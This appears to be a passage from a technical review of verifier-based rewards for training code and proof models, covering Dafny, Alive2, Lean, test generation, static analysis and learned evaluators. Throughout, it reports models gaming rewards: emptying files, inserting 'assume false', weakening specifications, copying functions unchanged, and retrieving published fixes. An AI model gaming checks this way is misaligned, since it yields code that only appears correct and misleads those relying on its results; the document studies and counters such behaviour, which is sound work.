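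The third submission in the earlier example benefited in a similar way. Dafny reports a failed assertion, then assumes it holds for the rest of the method. The model asserted the missing fact, which replaced a failed postcondition with a failed assertion and raised its score from 0.67 to 1. A false assertion could presumably have the same effect. A program with a failed assertion cannot earn the bonus for verifying, so the problem is most serious on hard tasks where every attempt fails, which are also the tasks where partial credit is most useful.

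Ma and colleagues reduced this problem in code generation with a second model, which they trained on annotation repair and then froze. This model replaces the proof hints in each submission with its own, and the episode is given the higher of the original and repaired scores. In the array example, the model added the missing invariants to the correct program, which then passed verification and scored 3.

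### What the training achieved

The largest model had 35 billion parameters. After training, it made one attempt at each DafnyBench program that Ma and colleagues had held out of training, 129 for annotation repair and 124 for code generation. The table gives the share that verified with an unaltered specification:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
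| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit, penalties and bonus | 76.7% | 93.5% |

In code generation, the full reward produced 116 verified programs, compared with 88 for the pass-or-fail reward. In annotation repair, the full reward produced 99, compared with 97.

Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage in code generation to groups in which every attempt fails. This probably accounts for part of it, but the untrained model had almost the same success rate on both tasks, so the average success rate can't explain why partial credit helped so much more on one of them. The second model doesn't explain the gap either, since training with the full reward still reached 88.7% without it. The pass-or-fail reward also had no penalties for cheating, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit.

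These scores are all somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on the held-out programs. They also tested two commercial models without this training. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, reached verification rates of 97.6% in code generation and 95.4% in annotation repair. Training brought the smaller model close to Opus in code generation but not in annotation repair.

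In code generation, smaller models improved less. Those with 4 to 14 billion parameters rose from 42–43% to 50–53%. In annotation repair, every smaller model gained more than the largest one's 9.3 points, but all started much lower and none finished above 53.2%. According to Ma and colleagues, the mid-sized models wrote correct invariants but ran out of turns before completing the proofs.

The second benchmark, SWE-Proof, consists of 500 issues from real Python projects. For each issue, a Nagini program of about 146 lines models the behaviour that a fix should produce. The largest model improved from 56.3% to 100% in code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% in annotation repair. The held-out sets contain 109 and 58 tasks, but only the 100% score is possible with sets of those sizes, and all four scores match multiples of 1/32. They may therefore come from a smaller sample, and 100% on 32 tasks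 would be much weaker evidence than 100% on 109.

Partial credit wasn't enough for weaker models on this benchmark. Models with up to 14 billion parameters never exceeded 3.4% in annotation repair, even when Ma and colleagues extended one run to 120 steps. An obligation ratio can rank failed attempts, but this helps only if the model produces some that are usefully better than others.

A verified Nagini program also doesn't guarantee a working fix, because the proof covers a model of the project's behaviour and not the project's own code. In a further experiment, the language model had to write both the Nagini program and a change to the repository. By the last evaluation, 87.2% of the Nagini programs verified, but only 72.5% of the repository changes passed the project's hidden tests, so at least 14.7% of attempts had a valid proof but a failed fix. The reward included both test results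 and the verifier's findings, so the rise in the test pass rate from 59.6% to 72.5% can't be attributed to formal verification alone.

### What partial credit costs

A pass-or-fail reward needs one verification per submission. Partial credit also requires Dafny to check the obligations separately, so that one failure can't hide another, and to check the new version when the second model rewrites the proof hints.

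Annotation repair adds hidden probes, which are proof hints taken from a known solution and never shown to the model. The system inserts each probe into the submission as an assertion and checks whether the model's own invariants are strong enough to prove it. It can't insert the probes as extra invariants, because the verifier could then use them in their own proofs.

Ma and colleagues removed 4,592 invariants and assertions from the DafnyBench programs to create the repair tasks. They discarded about two thirds of the possible probes because Dafny could prove them without help from the model. The remaining probes average about two per program, although most programs have none.

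Even with this extra work, verification took up a small part of each training step. A step with the largest model took about an hour on 32 A100 GPUs. The update took just over half of that time and generation about a third, leaving less than ten minutes for all reward computation that didn't overlap with generation. Ma and colleagues report that a lower time limit would not shorten the step.

Each check had a time limit of 30 seconds in Dafny and 90 in Nagini, and a timeout counted as a failure. The system reused the result when the model submitted the same program twice. It also kept Nagini running between checks, which made each Nagini check about ten times as fast.

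Ma and colleagues' run may have needed about as many checks per step as the EPFL run, where Lean took 40% of each step, so the contrast between them is smaller than it seems. Each of Ma and colleagues' steps had 128 to 256 episodes, with about two submissions per episode in code generation. If the system checks each submission with and without the second model's hints, scoring a step takes up to about 1,000 checks, compared with 1,024 in the EPFL run. Even if every check took the full 30 seconds, 64 workers could finish them in about eight minutes. That would nearly double a ten-minute step but add little to an hour of generation and updates, especially when most checks run during generation.

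Training took a lot of compute even though verification took little. The main runs lasted 110 to 185 steps and took about a week each on 32 GPUs. Code generation also required a separate run to train the second model.

### Programs that verify for the wrong reasons

During one annotation-repair episode, the model submitted an essentially empty file, which Dafny accepted because there was nothing left to prove. The obligation ratio was 0.4, but the missing specification lowered the score by 1, to −0.6. In the next turn, the model restored the program, added an invariant and received the full score of 3.

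Another task had a specification that was impossible to satisfy. It required a method to return a whole number z with x < z² < y whenever y exceeds x by more than 2. For x = 4 and y = 8, no such z exists, because 2² is 4 and 3² is 9. The model detected this and wrote `assume false`, which allows Dafny to prove anything that follows. Dafny accepted the program with an obligation ratio of 1, so a reward based only on its verdict would have given the program full marks. The model had also altered the specification, so the actual score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3.

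The model's next turn included reasoning about whether a differently worded assumption would pass. Ma and colleagues search for constructs on a forbidden list, so their protection depends on that list being complete. Comparing specifications is more reliable because the submitted version must match a known original.

Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions failed these checks, depending on the model. Many of the failures may have been careless edits, but rewarding them would still have made them more common. During training with the penalties, the failure rate fell to nearly zero for the largest model on DafnyBench.

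### When the model writes the specification

The specification can't be fixed in advance if the model's task is to write it. Yan and colleagues gave models a Dafny program and asked them to add preconditions, postconditions and invariants that describe what it does. Their first reward had two parts, one for code that compiles and one for a specification that Dafny can verify against the program.

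With this reward, the share of outputs that verified rose throughout training while the quality of the specifications fell. The models learned to replace clauses that Dafny couldn't prove with trivial ones. Dafny's verdicts were correct, since the programs did satisfy these weak specifications. The reward was flawed because it didn't measure how much a specification required of the program. A true and useful clause could lower the reward if Dafny failed to prove it, so leaving it out was safer.

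Yan and colleagues then added a third part, the subset reward, which compares the model's specification with a reference. Dafny has to prove two statements:

1. Every input allowed by the reference precondition is also allowed by the model's precondition.
2. For those inputs, the model's postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

The absolute-value function on Dafny's `int` type shows what these conditions add. Suppose the reference specification allows every input x and requires the output y to equal x when x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise.

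| Model's specification | Does the code satisfy it? | Does it earn the subset reward? |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | Yes | No |
| y ≥ 0 | Yes | No, it also allows y = 5 when x = 3 |
| Only for x ≥ 0: y = x | Yes | No, it excludes negative inputs |
| y ≥ 0, and y is either x or −x | Yes | Yes |

All four specifications would earn the verification reward, but only the last describes the function completely. The system needs both rewards. A postcondition that is always false would pass the second comparison, because a false statement implies everything, but no program that returns a result can satisfy it.

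With the subset reward, the quality of the specifications stopped falling, but slightly fewer of them verified. Yan and colleagues also tested their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, on 300 programs that combine several functions. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its specifications that verified from 8.3%, after supervised training alone, to 14.0%. The share that were at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% but was still only 7.7%, or about 23 of the 300 programs.

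Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications. If a reference leaves out an important property, the model being trained can leave it out too and get the full reward. The model sometimes went further, though. For about 8% of the programs, at least one of 128 attempts after reinforcement learning contained a meaningful postcondition that had not appeared in any of 128 attempts before it.

Yan and colleagues don't break down the training time, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the checking rate. Reinforcement learning for the three-billion-parameter model took about 20 hours on 32 GPUs, with 40 passes through 4,500 programs and four attempts at each program per pass. That is 720,000 attempts, or about ten per second. If 64 workers had handled the checks, they could have spent at most about 6.4 seconds on each attempt on average. Checking an attempt can involve comparing specifications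 as well as ordinary verification, so most of these programs must have been quick to check.

### Using the original program as the specification

Compiler optimization doesn't require writing a specification, because the optimized program only has to do the same thing as the original. Fang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate `instcombine`, a part of the LLVM compiler that replaces short sequences of instructions with simpler ones. The model receives one unoptimized function and writes an optimized version, and Alive2 checks whether the change is valid.

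Nobody can weaken this specification, but a model can easily satisfy it by returning the original function unchanged. Before training, 73.2% of the model's outputs passed Alive2, but most of these were copies. Only 16.4% of all outputs were both correct and different from the original.

The first reward therefore also compares the output with LLVM's own optimized version:

r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b

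Here t is 1 if the output has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it equivalent to the original, and m is 1 if it matches LLVM's version exactly. The last term, b, measures how similar its text is to LLVM's version, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives four levels of reward:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | b |
| Right format, but not proved equivalent | 1 + b |
| Proved equivalent, but different from LLVM's version | 2 + b |
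| Identical to LLVM's version | 4 |

The similarity score gives partial credit without another call to Alive2. It is a cruder measure than the obligation ratio, since a one-character mistake can make an almost identical function wrong. But any function that Alive2 proves equivalent scores at least 2, and a correctly formatted function that Alive2 doesn't prove equivalent scores at most 2.

An unchanged copy also earns 2 + b, so copying is safer than attempting an optimization. A later stage of training removed this incentive with a reward for speed. This reward depends on u, the estimated running time of the original divided by that of the new version. It is zero unless Alive2 proves equivalence and u is greater than 1, so a copy, which has u = 1, earns nothing. For proven versions with u above 1, the reward increases with u up to a limit.

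GRPO often collapsed when Fang and colleagues applied it directly, even with the similarity score, because most attempts failed. They collected the model's mistakes and Alive2's error messages from such a run and used them to train a new copy of the model to write a first attempt, predict what Alive2 would report, and correct the attempt if necessary. They then continued reinforcement learning from this copy, with an additional reward for predicting Alive2's response. Scoring both the first attempt and the final answer can require two checks per rollout.

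Fang and colleagues tested the models on 4,386 functions:

| Alive2's result | Before training | After training for correctness | After training for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and changed | 16.4% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Correct copy of the original | 56.8% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Incorrect or invalid | 25.4% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| No verdict | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The final model made functions an estimated 2.30 times as fast on average, while `instcombine` made them 2.39 times as fast. Both estimates are based on the cost of each instruction, not measured running times. The model did better than `instcombine` on 20.1% of functions and worse on 22.6%. One function stored two zeros and read them back, and the model reduced it to a single instruction that returns 0, which `instcombine` had not done.

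Alive2's checks were rarely inconclusive, but Fang and colleagues had chosen functions that Alive2 was likely to be able to check. They excluded functions longer than 2,048 tokens and those for which Alive2 timed out on LLVM's own optimization or found that optimization incorrect. When Taneja and colleagues used Alive2 to check rewritten loops, the result was inconclusive for about a quarter of the programs that passed testing. An inconclusive check sets a to 0 in the reward, so harder functions would have produced many more false negatives.

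Loops also caused false positives. Fang and colleagues found a couple of test functions on which Alive2 gave the wrong answer, probably because it checks only a limited number of iterations. They consider such errors rare because `instcombine` seldom makes complicated changes to loops. A reward based on Alive2 would be less reliable for optimizations that restructure loops.

### Why the checks were affordable

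The three systems reduced the cost of verification in different ways:

| | Ma and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Code and proof hints | Specification and proof hints | An optimized function |
| Source of the specification | The benchmark | The model, compared with Claude's version | The original function |
| Typical program | Median of 31 lines in DafnyBench repair tasks | About 600 tokens | At most 2,048 tokens |
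| How the verifier handles loops | Invariants from the model | Invariants from the model | A limited number of iterations |
| Model size | 1.7–35 billion parameters | 0.5–14 billion | 3 billion |

Most of the programs were small, with a median of two loop invariants in DafnyBench. A small model makes generation and updates faster but doesn't speed up verification. Verification can then take up a larger share of each training step, because there is less other work to overlap with it.

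The selection of training problems may matter as much as any of these choices. Ma and colleagues built tasks from programs whose reference proofs already verified with their tools. Yan and colleagues kept translated programs only if Dafny accepted them within ten rounds of repair. Fang and colleagues removed functions on which Alive2 timed out. Each training problem therefore had at least one correct answer that the verifier was known to handle. Ordinary software would include many programs without such an answer, and timeouts would probably be more common.

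The experiments also don't show whether verification is worth the resources it uses compared with ordinary tests. Ma and colleagues compared their reward with imitation and a pass-or-fail verdict, Yan and colleagues compared different uses of Dafny, and Fang and colleagues compared their model with models trained by imitation. A direct comparison would train the same model on the same programs with a test-based reward, then use the verifier to judge both results.

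## Which cheaper program checks are used instead, and what do they miss?

Symbolic execution takes much less compute if a trainer runs it once per problem before training, rather than once per rollout. The tool generates test inputs by analyzing a known correct solution, and the trainer then only has to run each new program on those inputs. Other checks that take little compute are static analysis, which inspects code for suspicious patterns without running it, and tests generated by a language model. None of these checks can show that a program is correct on every input.

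### Symbolic execution before training

Sakharova and colleagues used CrossHair in this way. CrossHair requires the type of every input, which the APPS solutions don't declare, so they first inferred the types from sample inputs with a tool called MonkeyType. They left out tasks without sample inputs and tasks whose solution was not a single standalone function. For the remaining 2,402 tasks, CrossHair generated inputs that exercise the paths through the reference solution.

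A small code model, CodeT5, then wrote 100 programs for each task. The researchers ran these 240,200 programs on the new inputs and sorted them into four categories: doesn't compile, crashes, fails a test or passes every test. They used these labels to train a critic, a second network that predicts a program's category from its code. They based the reward on the critic's predictions rather than directly on the test results.

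Analyzing every program separately would have taken 100 times as many CrossHair runs. Sakharova and colleagues don't report how long CrossHair took, but a slow analysis would have delayed the preparation, not the training steps.

The number of tests per task grew only modestly. The paper reports that the mean rose from 1 to 5 and the median from 5.16 to 7.22, but the labels are probably swapped, because a median of whole numbers can't be 5.16.

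The next table compares the results with CodeRL, an earlier system that used the original tests. Pass@5 allows five attempts per problem.

| | CodeRL | With CrossHair's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's accuracy | 31.0% | 42.5% |
| Pass@5, all problems | 4.23% | 4.37% |
| Pass@5, introductory problems | 10.11% | 9.42% |
| Pass@5, interview problems | 3.09% | 3.52% |
| Pass@5, competition problems | 1.90% | 1.91% |

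The critic became much more accurate, but the model that writes the programs hardly improved. On 2,500 test problems, a gain of 0.14 percentage points is three or four problems, which could easily be chance. A second critic, trained from scratch on the new data, was also more accurate than CodeRL's, at 34.5%, but the model trained with it rose only from 3.33% before reinforcement learning to 3.44%.

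Sakharova and colleagues suggest that the training problems may differ too much from the test problems, and that their training settings may have been poor. Another likely reason is that even the better critic put more than half of the programs in the wrong category, so much of the information in the new tests never reached the model. CodeRL's developers had also trained on the original APPS tasks, whereas the new models used the filtered set, so the tests were not the only difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well CrossHair's tests would work as a direct reward.

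A fixed set of tests can also miss bugs because CrossHair follows the paths of the reference solution, and a rollout can contain different ones. For example, an absolute-value function that returns 0 for every number above 1,000 passes tests on the inputs −1 and 5, because neither input reaches the extra branch.

According to *ConcoLixir* (2026), tools like CrossHair lose symbolic information when a value passes into an external function, so CrossHair can also miss paths in the reference itself.

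### Tests that a language model generates

*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a language model to write two programs for each problem. One generates typical, extreme and complex inputs, and the other checks that an input obeys the limits in the problem statement.

One example is a problem about collecting candies from a row of up to 50 boxes. The generator's extreme inputs include a single box with one candy and a row of 50 boxes of the same colour. The system discards inputs that break the problem's rules, then runs a known correct solution on the rest to get the expected outputs. This filtering removes about a quarter to a half of the inputs, depending on the language model.

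Ye and colleagues applied the method to TACO, a collection of competition problems. The problems originally had an average of 63.5 tests each, but 40% had five or fewer. The new tests averaged 107 per problem, which is a lot to run on every rollout.

To reduce the number of tests, language models of different sizes write incorrect solutions like those that programmers of different skill levels would write. The system keeps the tests that expose these errors, those with the longest and shortest inputs, and some chosen at random, which leaves about 20 per problem. Ye and colleagues also tried choosing tests by how much code they cover, but this worked poorly on competition problems. CrossHair's tests may have the same weakness, since they also aim to cover code.

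| Tests | Incorrect programs detected |
|---|---|
| Original TACO tests | 89.3% |
| All Themis tests | 95.6% |
| Reduced Themis tests | 94.7% |
| Tests from an earlier method, EvalPlus | 66.2% |

The reduced test set accepts 5.3% of incorrect programs, half as many as the original tests. If all eight rollouts for a problem are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a reward falls from 60% to 35%. The real improvement may be smaller because Ye and colleagues produced the incorrect programs for this evaluation with the same method they used to select the tests, and a model in training may make other mistakes.

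They then trained four seven-billion-parameter Qwen models on the original and the reduced tests. Each score below is an average over LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and stricter versions of MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python problems.

| Model | Before training | Original tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
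| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

The paper lists an average of 56.7 for the first model with Themis tests, but the three scores behind it average 53.9. With this correction, the better tests raised all four models' averages by 0.8 to 1.8 points. These gains are small enough that repeated training runs would be useful to check them.

Very weak tests hurt training more. When Ye and colleagues trained the last model on 10,000 random problems from another collection, KodCode, its score fell from 57.2 to 56.7. The tests accepted so many programs that the rewards soon approached 1, and most groups had no differences in reward for GRPO to learn from. Removing easy problems and those with few tests raised the score to 57.7, and adding Themis tests raised it to 58.8.

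Tests are also easier to run in parallel than proofs. The system treats each test as a separate job, so several processor cores can work on one program at the same time, while Lean can't normally split a single proof across cores.

### When the tests don't match the task

More tests don't help if they check the wrong thing. This is common in repairs to real software, where trainers usually take the tests from the developers' original fix. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found tasks whose tests checked behaviour unrelated to the task description, and others whose tests required a spelling mistake from the original code. A correct repair can fail such tests, producing a false negative.

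The Qwen Team built an automated judge that reads the task description, explores the project and decides whether the tests match the task. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it often solved. Training without the faulty tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left results on a third about the same. Symbolic execution of the original fix wouldn't have removed these faults, because the tests it generated would expect the same unrelated behaviour or misspelling.

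Models can also pass good tests by cheating, such as by finding the published fix. In the Qwen Team's training data, attempts that retrieved parts of a solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. With the judge and monitoring of the model's actions, the share of benchmark tasks solved through shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. A formal verifier would not prevent this, because a copied fix can be correct.

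### Rewarding tidy code

Pylint is a static-analysis tool that checks Python code for errors such as undefined names, and for unused variables and poor style. It gives each program a score of up to 10. With its default weights, one style warning in a program of ten statements lowers the score by 1 point, and one error lowers it by 5. A function that returns its input unchanged contains nothing suspicious, so Pylint can give it a high score even if the task was to compute the absolute value.

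Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, divided this score by 10 and used it as a reward. They trained two diffusion language models, which start with a masked program and fill in the pieces over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. The results for one of them, DiffuCoder, look surprisingly good for Pylint:

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
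| Test results | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Any code in the required format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Code that parses | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |

On HumanEval, DiffuCoder scores 13.2 points higher when trained with Pylint rewards than with test rewards, but rewarding only the right format already gives 11.3 of those points. The format reward quickly approached its maximum, so it can't have taught the model much. Plausibly, DiffuCoder already scored about 65 before this training, and training with test rewards made it worse. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the starting score, so the table isn't enough to confirm this.

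The result for test rewards is also unusually low. *DiffuCoder* (2025) reports a small gain under its own evaluation settings, from 72.0 on HumanEval before reinforcement learning to 73.2 after training with tests. Those settings differ from the ones used for the low result, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

Ouyang and colleagues describe their measure as the share of problems for which all three attempts are correct. The HumanEval scores don't fit this description, because the benchmark has 164 problems and no whole number of them gives 53.9%. They do fit an average over all 492 attempts, which is closer to the developers' measure and makes the low result harder to explain.

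Pylint helped the second model, Dream-Coder, much less. Its scores were 1.8 points higher with Pylint than with test rewards on HumanEval, 0.4 higher on LiveCodeBench, and 0.1 lower on MBPP. Ouyang and colleagues also used only one random seed. These results are a reason to try Pylint when nearly every program fails the tests, but they don't show that it is generally a better reward than tests. Models that write from left to right may respond differently.

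Replacing tests with Pylint cut the time per rollout by only a little under 10%, from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds, so most of the time went to other work, presumably generation. Fast static checks can't speed up training much when the tests are already quick.

Pylint can still provide a signal when every program fails its tests. Suppose four incorrect programs get Pylint scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Standard GRPO gives them advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the update favours the highest-scoring program even though it is incorrect. Scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97 would give the same advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a trivial difference in style can affect the update as much as a serious error.

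Adding Pylint to a test reward takes little extra time but doesn't always help. When Ouyang and colleagues combined test results with scores for format, syntax and Pylint, DiffuCoder's time per rollout rose by 0.4 seconds, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 14.9 to 10.8. The model could raise its total reward by improving the easy parts of the reward without solving more problems.

One solution is to count the extra score only if the program passes its tests. Masud and colleagues describe a system that applies this rule to a reward for good reasoning. With Pylint, the same rule would stop a tidy incorrect program from outscoring an untidy correct one, but it would not help when every program fails.

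### Penalties for insecure code

Static analysis can also look for problems that ordinary tests rarely cover. Bandit searches Python code for security risks such as `eval`, a function that runs text as code. A program that uses `eval` on a user's input may pass every test and still let an attacker run commands.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combined Bandit with a score for working code:

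reward = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score

The functional score is 0 for a program that doesn't parse, 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it runs without crashing and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The security score is 1 if Bandit finds nothing and falls with each problem it finds.

This scoring gives a lot of credit to programs that do very little. A program that prints the wrong answer but contains no security risk earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, and in the pilot, even programs that didn't parse got the full 0.4 for security. In a separate comparison of three untrained models, the model that passed the fewest tests (1.3%) had the highest share of programs with no security findings (99.7%), while the model that passed the most (14.3%) had the lowest (96.3%). This may be because Bandit had less usable code to inspect from the weaker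 model.

Sijwali and Saha evaluated each version of their trained model on only 20 problems. Bandit found no security issues in any of the programs, so every program got the same security score and the pilot can't show whether the penalty works. The best version passed at least one test on one problem, and the others passed no tests. Sijwali and Saha call for a larger evaluation with separate tests of each part of the reward.

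Other systems also combine several checks. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao et al., 2025) uses static analysis for security and maintainability and unit tests for correctness. *SynthFix* (2026), which repairs security flaws, gives the most weight to tests where they can run. Where they can't, it relies on syntax, style, similarity to a reference and Semgrep, subtracting points for each known vulnerability pattern that Semgrep finds. New kinds of vulnerability may not match any of these patterns.

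### One failing input out of four billion

The differences between these checks are clearest on an error that affects a single input. Suppose a model writes this version of the absolute-value function, and a precondition excludes the smallest 32-bit integer:

```
int32 abs(int32 x) {
    if (5 * x + 3 == 1000000003) return -1;
    if (x < 0) return -x;
    return x;
}
```

The function fails only when x is 200,000,000. The chance that 1,000 uniformly random tests include that number is 1,000 / 2³², or about 2.3 in 10 million. It would take roughly three billion tests to have an even chance of finding it. Testing extreme values wouldn't find it either, because 200,000,000 is far from both ends of the range.

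At the first branch, symbolic execution queries the solver for an x that satisfies 5x + 3 = 1,000,000,003. The solver returns 200,000,000, and the function returns −1 for that input, so one query is enough to reject the program. This only works if the tool analyzes the rollout itself. Tests that CrossHair generates from a normal reference solution would almost certainly miss the error, because the reference doesn't contain this branch.

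Recording which lines run during the tests takes much less computation and would also raise suspicion, because `return -1` never runs. That wouldn't prove the line is wrong, but the trainer could send only programs with unexecuted lines to a solver. This filter would miss the original absolute-value function, because ordinary tests run all of its lines without revealing the fault.

Most programming errors affect more than one input. If a program fails on a fraction f of all inputs, n independent random tests miss the error with probability (1 − f)ⁿ:

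| Inputs on which the program fails | Missed by 20 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Almost never |
| 1% | 82% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 37% |
| One in 2³² | Almost always | Almost always |

Well-chosen tests catch more errors than random ones, which is why 20 Themis tests can detect most incorrect programs. But when every test misses an error, the faulty program gets the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favor the correct one. One failure in four billion inputs is unimportant for many uses, but it can matter a great deal in security-critical code, because an attacker can search for the failing input and use it.

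A solver handles numerical conditions like the one above well, but may fail if the condition depends on a library function or the meaning of a text. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) describes a system that uses a solver for paths with numerical conditions and a language model for paths that a solver handles poorly. This may find more failing inputs, but if the language model finds none, that doesn't prove that none exist.

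The following table compares the main options. The last column refers to the function above.

| Check | Cost per rollout | Coverage | Typical error | Finds the faulty input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Short runs for small programs, longer for whole projects | Inputs the developers chose | Accepts programs that fail on other inputs | Almost never |
| Reduced Themis tests | About 20 short runs, after generating tests once | Typical, extreme and complex inputs | Accepts unfamiliar mistakes | Almost never |
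| CrossHair tests from a reference | A few short runs, after one analysis per problem | Paths that CrossHair finds in the reference | Accepts errors in a rollout's own branches | Almost never |
| Pylint | A quick inspection | Common coding errors and style | Accepts tidy programs that give wrong answers | No |
| Bandit | A quick inspection | Known security risks | Gives full marks to harmless programs that don't work | No |
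| Symbolic execution of the rollout | From milliseconds to hours | All inputs on the paths it finishes | Reaches the time limit without a verdict | Yes, with one query |
| Formal verification | Often seconds, sometimes minutes or more | Every input the specification allows | Rejects correct code if the proof is incomplete or too slow | Yes, it can't prove the function correct |

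## Can a learned model stand in for the verifier?

A learned evaluator is a neural network trained to predict the result of a verifier or a test run. It runs on GPUs, and its running time depends mostly on the length of the text, so it can't get stuck in a long search the way Lean can. But some of its predictions are wrong, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the errors. Milikic and colleagues measured the time saved and the damage caused by such errors, using three evaluators that predict Lean's results.

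### Predicting Lean's verdict

The training data consisted of 4.84 million Lean programs, 44.8% of them valid. Most public collections contain mainly correct proofs, so the researchers had a fine-tuned Qwen model write further attempts at the same theorems to add invalid examples. Lean labeled each program as valid or invalid.

The smallest evaluator, ModernBERT, has 395 million parameters and outputs a probability that the proof is valid. The eight-billion-parameter one-token classifier takes the program as input and outputs "true" or "false". The four-billion-parameter feedback model rewrites the program, inserting the goal states and error messages it predicts Lean will produce. If it inserts an error message, the proof counts as invalid. For the failed 3/2/3 proof from the first section, the feedback model predicted the correct goal state, then an error at the step that fails.

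The cascade, the most accurate of the standard setups, combines two of these evaluators. The one-token classifier rejects every proof it scores below 0.5, and the feedback model decides whether to accept the rest.

Milikic and colleagues tested the evaluators on 68,932 proofs written by three public models, 40.8% of them valid:

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 58.6% | 264 |
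| One-token classifier | 75.2% | 4.9 |
| Feedback model | 85.1% | 3.27 |
| Cascade | 87.8% | 3.48 |
| Lean, 64 workers | Exact | 0.835 |

ModernBERT's verdicts were slightly less accurate than rejecting every proof, which would be right 59.2% of the time. It scored a valid proof above an invalid one in 86% of pairs, so its scores were informative, but 0.5 was a poor threshold. Raising the threshold of the one-token classifier to 0.86 increased its accuracy from 75.2% to 83.1%.

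The feedback model was more accurate than the one-token classifier despite being half the size, plausibly because writing out the goal states makes it follow the proof step by step. Writing this much text is normally slow, but most of it repeats the input. The system therefore guesses the next eight tokens by copying them from the program, and the model checks all eight at once, which made it about three times as fast.

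The cascade kept 97.4% of the valid proofs. Given its overall accuracy, it must have accepted about 19% of the invalid ones, so roughly nine in ten of its errors were false positives. In one example, a proof about the order of a group element cited a theorem called `orderOf_conj`. Lean rejected the proof because no theorem of that name exists, but the feedback model treated the theorem as real and predicted that the proof was valid. A model in training could be rewarded for inventing theorems with plausible names.

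On one H100 GPU, the cascade was 4.2 times as fast as the 64 Lean workers. This ratio depends heavily on the proofs and the Lean setup. The Lean speed was measured while collecting the test proofs, with a limit of 180 seconds per command. In training, the same number of workers was nearly three times as fast.

### The hybrid reward, step by step

Milikic and colleagues ran the cascade and Lean side by side and used whatever Lean had finished:

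1. The model writes 1,024 proofs. The system then unloads it from the eight GPUs to make room for the evaluators.
2. The 64 Lean workers start checking the proofs, with a limit of 60 seconds each. At the same time, each GPU runs the cascade on 128 of them.
3. When the last GPU finishes, after 90 seconds on average, the system cancels all remaining Lean checks.
4. An output without code, or with a forbidden construct such as `sorry`, counts as incorrect. Any other output gets Lean's verdict if it arrived in time, and the cascade's prediction if it didn't.
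5. The system loads the model again and updates it with these rewards.

The cutoff is 90 seconds because the GPUs take that long, including the time to load and unload both evaluators, not because anyone chose it as the best value. By then, Lean has returned about 43% of the verdicts, so more than half of the rewards are predictions.

On a sample of rollouts from training, the cascade accepted 85.1% of valid proofs and 11.6% of invalid ones. If it is equally accurate on the proofs that Lean hasn't finished, the hybrid reward accepts about 92% of valid proofs and 7% of invalid ones. The measured agreement between the hybrid verdicts and Lean's, 92.5%, fits this estimate. The formula for random errors in the section on timeouts implies that, at these rates, the basic policy gradient would keep about 85% of its strength, compared with 74% for the cascade alone.

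The cascade can also recover some rewards lost to Lean's time limit. In the audit described earlier, it accepted 371 of the 463 correct proofs that had timed out after 60 seconds. The audit doesn't report how many incorrect timed-out proofs it also accepted, so this figure alone doesn't show how reliable the cascade is on proofs that time out.

### Training with predicted rewards

The researchers trained the same eight-billion-parameter model with several rewards, for one epoch (about 170 steps) each. They measured success on miniF2F by checking proofs with Lean, so an evaluator's mistakes couldn't inflate the scores.

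| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Hybrid with the cascade | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Hybrid with the cascade, second run | 62.7% | 72.1% | – |
| Cascade without Lean | 59.0% | 70.7% | – |
| Hybrid with the one-token classifier | 57.6% | 70.3% | – |
| Hybrid with ModernBERT | 48.4% | 63.1% | – |

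The hybrid reward shortened each step by 31% and the whole epoch from about 50 hours to 34, with nearly the same pass@1. Pass@32 was about one point higher in both hybrid runs than with Lean alone. Rewarding proofs that are slow to check might have caused this gain, but there was only one Lean-only run at this limit, and repeated evaluations of that model varied by 0.8 points.

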